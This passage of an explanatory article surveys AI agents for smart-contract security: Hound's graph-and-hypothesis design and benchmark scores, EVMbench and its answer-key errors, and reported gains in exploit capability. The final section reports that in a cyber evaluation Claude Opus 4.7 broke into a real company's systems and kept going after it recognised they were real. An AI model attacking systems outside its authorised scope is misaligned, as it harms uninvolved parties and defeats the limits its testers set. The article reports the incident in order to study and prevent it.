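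Nodes and edges can refer to the cards that support them, and Hound uses these references to retrieve code. When the agent investigates withdrawals, for example, it selects the relevant nodes, and Hound loads the cards for those nodes and the edges that touch them. Many AI tools instead search for text that resembles the question, which Mueller argues tends to bring up lookalike code. His method relies on the graph being right, so if the model never recorded the connection between two functions, loading one will not bring up the other.

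Hound stores each suspected flaw as a hypothesis, with a severity, the evidence so far and a confidence between 0 and 1. The confidence changes as the agent reads more code, and Hound rejects a hypothesis if its confidence falls to 0.1 or below. Mueller gives no formula for deriving confidence from the evidence, so the number is a model's judgement, not a measured probability. Hypotheses are saved between sessions, so a later run can return to them.

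Hound divides this work between models. A cheaper one, the Scout, explores the graphs and loads code. A stronger one, the Strategist, plans the investigations and proposes hypotheses. It plans from the graphs alone because they may make contradictions easier to spot, such as a permission check that protects most but not all routes to a function that moves money. The Strategist first directs a sweep of the project, by default until the agent has visited about 90% of it, and then turns to the most suspicious leads. At the end, a model in a third role, the Finalizer, checks the strongest hypotheses against the source files and confirms them, rejects them or leaves them open.

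Unlike Mythril, Hound does not depend on program-analysis tools, though it can use their results as extra evidence. Mueller's reason is that the best auditors in contests work mainly by reading code carefully in an editor. Not needing these tools lets Hound handle unfamiliar languages and code that does not compile, but it has no solver to check whether an attacker could reach a dangerous line.

### What Hound found

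Mueller tested Hound on five projects from ScaBench, a collection of real findings from smart-contract audits. Human auditors had reported 109 issues in these projects. The baseline was a simpler program that also analysed code with a language model. A scoring program from the blockchain company Nethermind compared each tool's reports with the human findings.

| Project | Known issues | Baseline: matches / reports | Hound: matches / reports |
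|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal Delegation | 17 | 0 / 10 | 2 / 42 |
| TN Contracts | 23 | 3 / 15 | 9 / 66 |
| Kinetiq | 25 | 3 / 22 | 5 / 128 |
| LamboWin | 14 | 2 / 14 | 5 / 54 |
| SecondSwap | 30 | 1 / 15 | 13 / 79 |
| **Total** | **109** | **9 / 76** | **34 / 369** |

Recall is the share of known issues that a tool finds. Hound's was 31.2%, against 8.3% for the baseline. Precision is the share of a tool's reports that match a known issue, and here Hound did slightly worse, with 9.2% against 11.8%. (Mueller's text gives 9.3% and 12.2%, but these are the figures that follow from his counts.) The F1 score combines the two measures and is high only when both are high:

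**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

Hound scored 14.2% and the baseline 9.7%.

The improvement was uneven. SecondSwap alone supplied 12 of Hound's 25 additional matches. On Kinetiq, Hound found two more issues than the baseline but made 106 more reports, and its F1 score was about half the baseline's.

Mueller credits the graphs and the hypotheses for the gain, but he did not test Hound without them. Hound also made nearly five times as many reports as the baseline, and some of its extra matches may have come from making more guesses. He doesn't say which models either tool used in the evaluation. Hound and ScaBench belong to the same GitHub organisation, so the test was not independent.

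For an auditor, the false leads would be the main problem. If each of Hound's 335 unmatched reports took 15 minutes to dismiss, checking them all would take about 84 hours across the five projects. Mueller acknowledges that Hound still produces many plausible but incorrect hypotheses. He proposes merging near-duplicates, requiring two independent pieces of evidence and recording which ideas the agent has already refuted. He also wants the agent to write and run small tests during the audit to rule out wrong ideas early. His target was fewer than eight reports per match, down from about eleven, while keeping recall at 30% or more.

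### Memory and feedback in the two designs

Hound keeps track of its recent work with something like MiniAGI's running summary. When a prompt reaches about three-quarters of the model's limit, Hound condenses the older history into notes and keeps roughly the last five actions in full. It stores its graphs and hypotheses outside that history, in files it updates piece by piece. If the notes lose a detail, the agent can reload the original lines of code through the graph. A mistaken assumption can still persist in a graph, as it can in MiniAGI's summary, but a later model can check it by following the graph's reference to the code.

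MiniAGI gets better feedback than Hound because it attacks a live machine and soon learns something from the result, even if it is only an error message. Hound reads code, so it can build a convincing account of a flaw that does not exist and won't discover the mistake unless it looks in the right place. This probably explains some of Hound's low precision, and it is a good reason for Mueller's plan to add tests.

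MiniAGI finished its penetration test after finding one way in, while Hound's coverage target keeps it working through the rest of the project. Hound's approach suits an audit better because the client wants to know about every serious flaw.

### Mueller's forecast

Mueller joined Sherlock in October 2025 as research lead for its AI auditing product. In the interview Sherlock published to announce his arrival, he said that AI was best at catching simpler vulnerabilities. He had seen benchmarks in which models caught around a quarter of the bugs in audit contests, close to Hound's 31%. He therefore recommended AI as a step before a human audit.

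He also expected AI to reach the level of a senior human auditor "in the next few years", given the right engineering around the models. He thought the difficulty would be flaws that depend on how a particular application is meant to work, which are often the most serious.

Five weeks later he sounded more confident. In Sherlock's *Inside the Lab* (2025), he described the new version of the company's product as "approaching human-level performance". He said it found more serious bugs and produced fewer false positives, but gave no figures. He still expected people to sort the findings, weigh technical severity against business impact, and stay "in the pilot seat for the foreseeable future". This appears to be his latest public statement on the subject.

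Both interviews are partly marketing, because Sherlock published them, employs Mueller and sells these audits. His October forecast is still specific enough to compare with later events.

### EVMbench

In February 2026, OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, which tests AI agents on smart contracts. It is named after the Ethereum Virtual Machine, which runs Ethereum's contracts. The first version had 120 vulnerabilities from 40 audits. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reported the best scores. *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security*, from the security firm Cantina, points out that the benchmark's three tasks used different numbers of vulnerabilities.

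| Task | What counts as success | Vulnerabilities | Best early score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The report contains a flaw that human auditors found | 120 | 45.6% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Patch | The fix stops the attack and the contract still works | 45 | 41.5% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
| Exploit | The agent drains the contract's funds on a private test blockchain | 24 | 72.2% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) now gives slightly different figures, with 117 vulnerabilities and a best exploit score of 71.0%. GPT-5, released about six months before GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 33.3%.

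Agents exploited a larger share of flaws than they detected, even though an attacker has to find a flaw before using it. However, the exploit score covers only 24 of the vulnerabilities. An attacking agent also needs only one route to the money and can keep trying until the balance changes, while an auditing agent has to find every flaw and gets no signal that it has finished. OpenAI observed agents that stopped after reporting a single issue.

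Detection is also harder to grade, because a program can check whether money has moved but can't easily determine whether an unexpected report describes a real flaw that the human auditors missed. EVMbench therefore measures recall and does not penalise false alarms, so a tool with Hound's precision would lose no points for them. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) re-ran the detection task with newer agents and added a measure of precision.

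The answer key also has errors. OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed part of the data set and judged at least four of its high-severity vulnerabilities invalid. One was that a trader could cancel the same order twice and collect two refunds. The contract prevents this by erasing the order's owner at the first cancellation and refusing any order without an owner. An agent that correctly ignored all four would lose about three percentage points in the detection task, enough to change its place in a close ranking.

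OpenZeppelin also warned that the models had probably seen many of the published audit reports in training. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) tested this concern with 22 real attacks that happened after every model they used had been released. They also repeated the original detection task with 26 combinations of models and agent programs. The best combination found 47.5% of the flaws, close to the original result.

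On the real attacks, the best agent detected 65% of the flaws, but none of the five agents that tried to exploit them succeeded in any of the 110 agent-incident pairings. Each agent worked without hints on a copy of the blockchain from just before the real attack and had to make a profit. The original EVMbench results had suggested that finding flaws was the main obstacle, but here exploiting them was harder, a difference that a single combined score would have hidden.

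### Exploits after March 2026

Peng and colleagues ran their tests in late February and early March, and stronger models soon surpassed their result on exploitation. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic reported in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they had tested the company's Claude Mythos Preview model on 12 smart contracts whose flaws became public after its training data ended. The model had to find each flaw and write the attack. It succeeded on all 12 within eight attempts per contract, taking $35 million in simulated funds.

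The contracts differed from those in Peng and colleagues' test, and having eight attempts helps considerably. Even so, 12 successes out of 12 make it hard to argue that AI agents can find recent flaws but not exploit them.

Cheng and colleagues found a similar change in ordinary software. They tested models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and all the models could trigger the flaws. Triggering a flaw may only crash the program, whereas a full exploit lets the attacker run code of their choice. Mythos Preview produced full exploits for 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model in the same setup produced any. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* likewise concludes that the model was a big jump in the ability to exploit code.

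### Is the forecast holding up?

Detection, the main subject of Mueller's forecast, has also improved. *Shuttle* (2026), published in November, describes a method for improving an audit workflow over eight rounds of revision. On 11 projects not used to choose the final version, average recall for medium, high and critical flaws rose from 28.6% to 70.3%. The model stayed the same, so the gain came from how the workflow used it, which supports Mueller's view that the engineering around a model matters a great deal. The initial 28.6% was also close to the quarter of bugs he had mentioned a year earlier.

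Daniel Stenberg, who receives bug reports as leader of the widely used curl software project, also said that the models' improvement became noticeable in early 2026 (Michigan Public, 2026).

None of these tests directly compares an AI system with a senior auditor on the same unfamiliar code. The benchmarks measure how many of the flaws found by human auditors a system also finds. Many of those flaws come from contests in which many auditors examined the code, and a senior auditor working alone would probably miss some of them. A recall of 70% could therefore be near a senior auditor's level, but recall doesn't count false alarms, and Hound produced enough of them that its output took a lot of work to check.

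Mueller's forecast looks reasonable little more than a year later, and may prove cautious. His advice to keep people involved also matches at least some current practice. Kirk Baird of the audit firm Sigma Prime wrote in *AI as a Force Multiplier for Security Engineers* (2026) that AI "has not replaced auditors" but has made strong ones faster. Like Sherlock, Sigma Prime sells audits, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

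### When a test reaches a real company

Exploit tests are safe only if the agent cannot reach anyone else's computers, and naming the target in the instructions does not ensure that. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking challenge whose fictional target shared its name with a real company. The prompt told the model, Claude Opus 4.7, that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In four runs, the model broke into the real company's systems. Each time it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that they were real and continued anyway. Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty test setup, but in a fuller assessment in September it also called the model's behaviour reckless, because Opus 4.7 had assumed the company was part of the exercise on the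 grounds that the name matched and the network could reach it. When researchers replayed parts of the runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The original prompt had not stated which systems were in scope, and Anthropic thinks clear limits would probably have prevented the incident. A tester should therefore list the exact systems the agent may attack, rule out all others and block access to them on the network. The network address in Mueller's objective for MiniAGI was more precise than a company name, but nothing in MiniAGI's code would have stopped a command aimed at a different machine.
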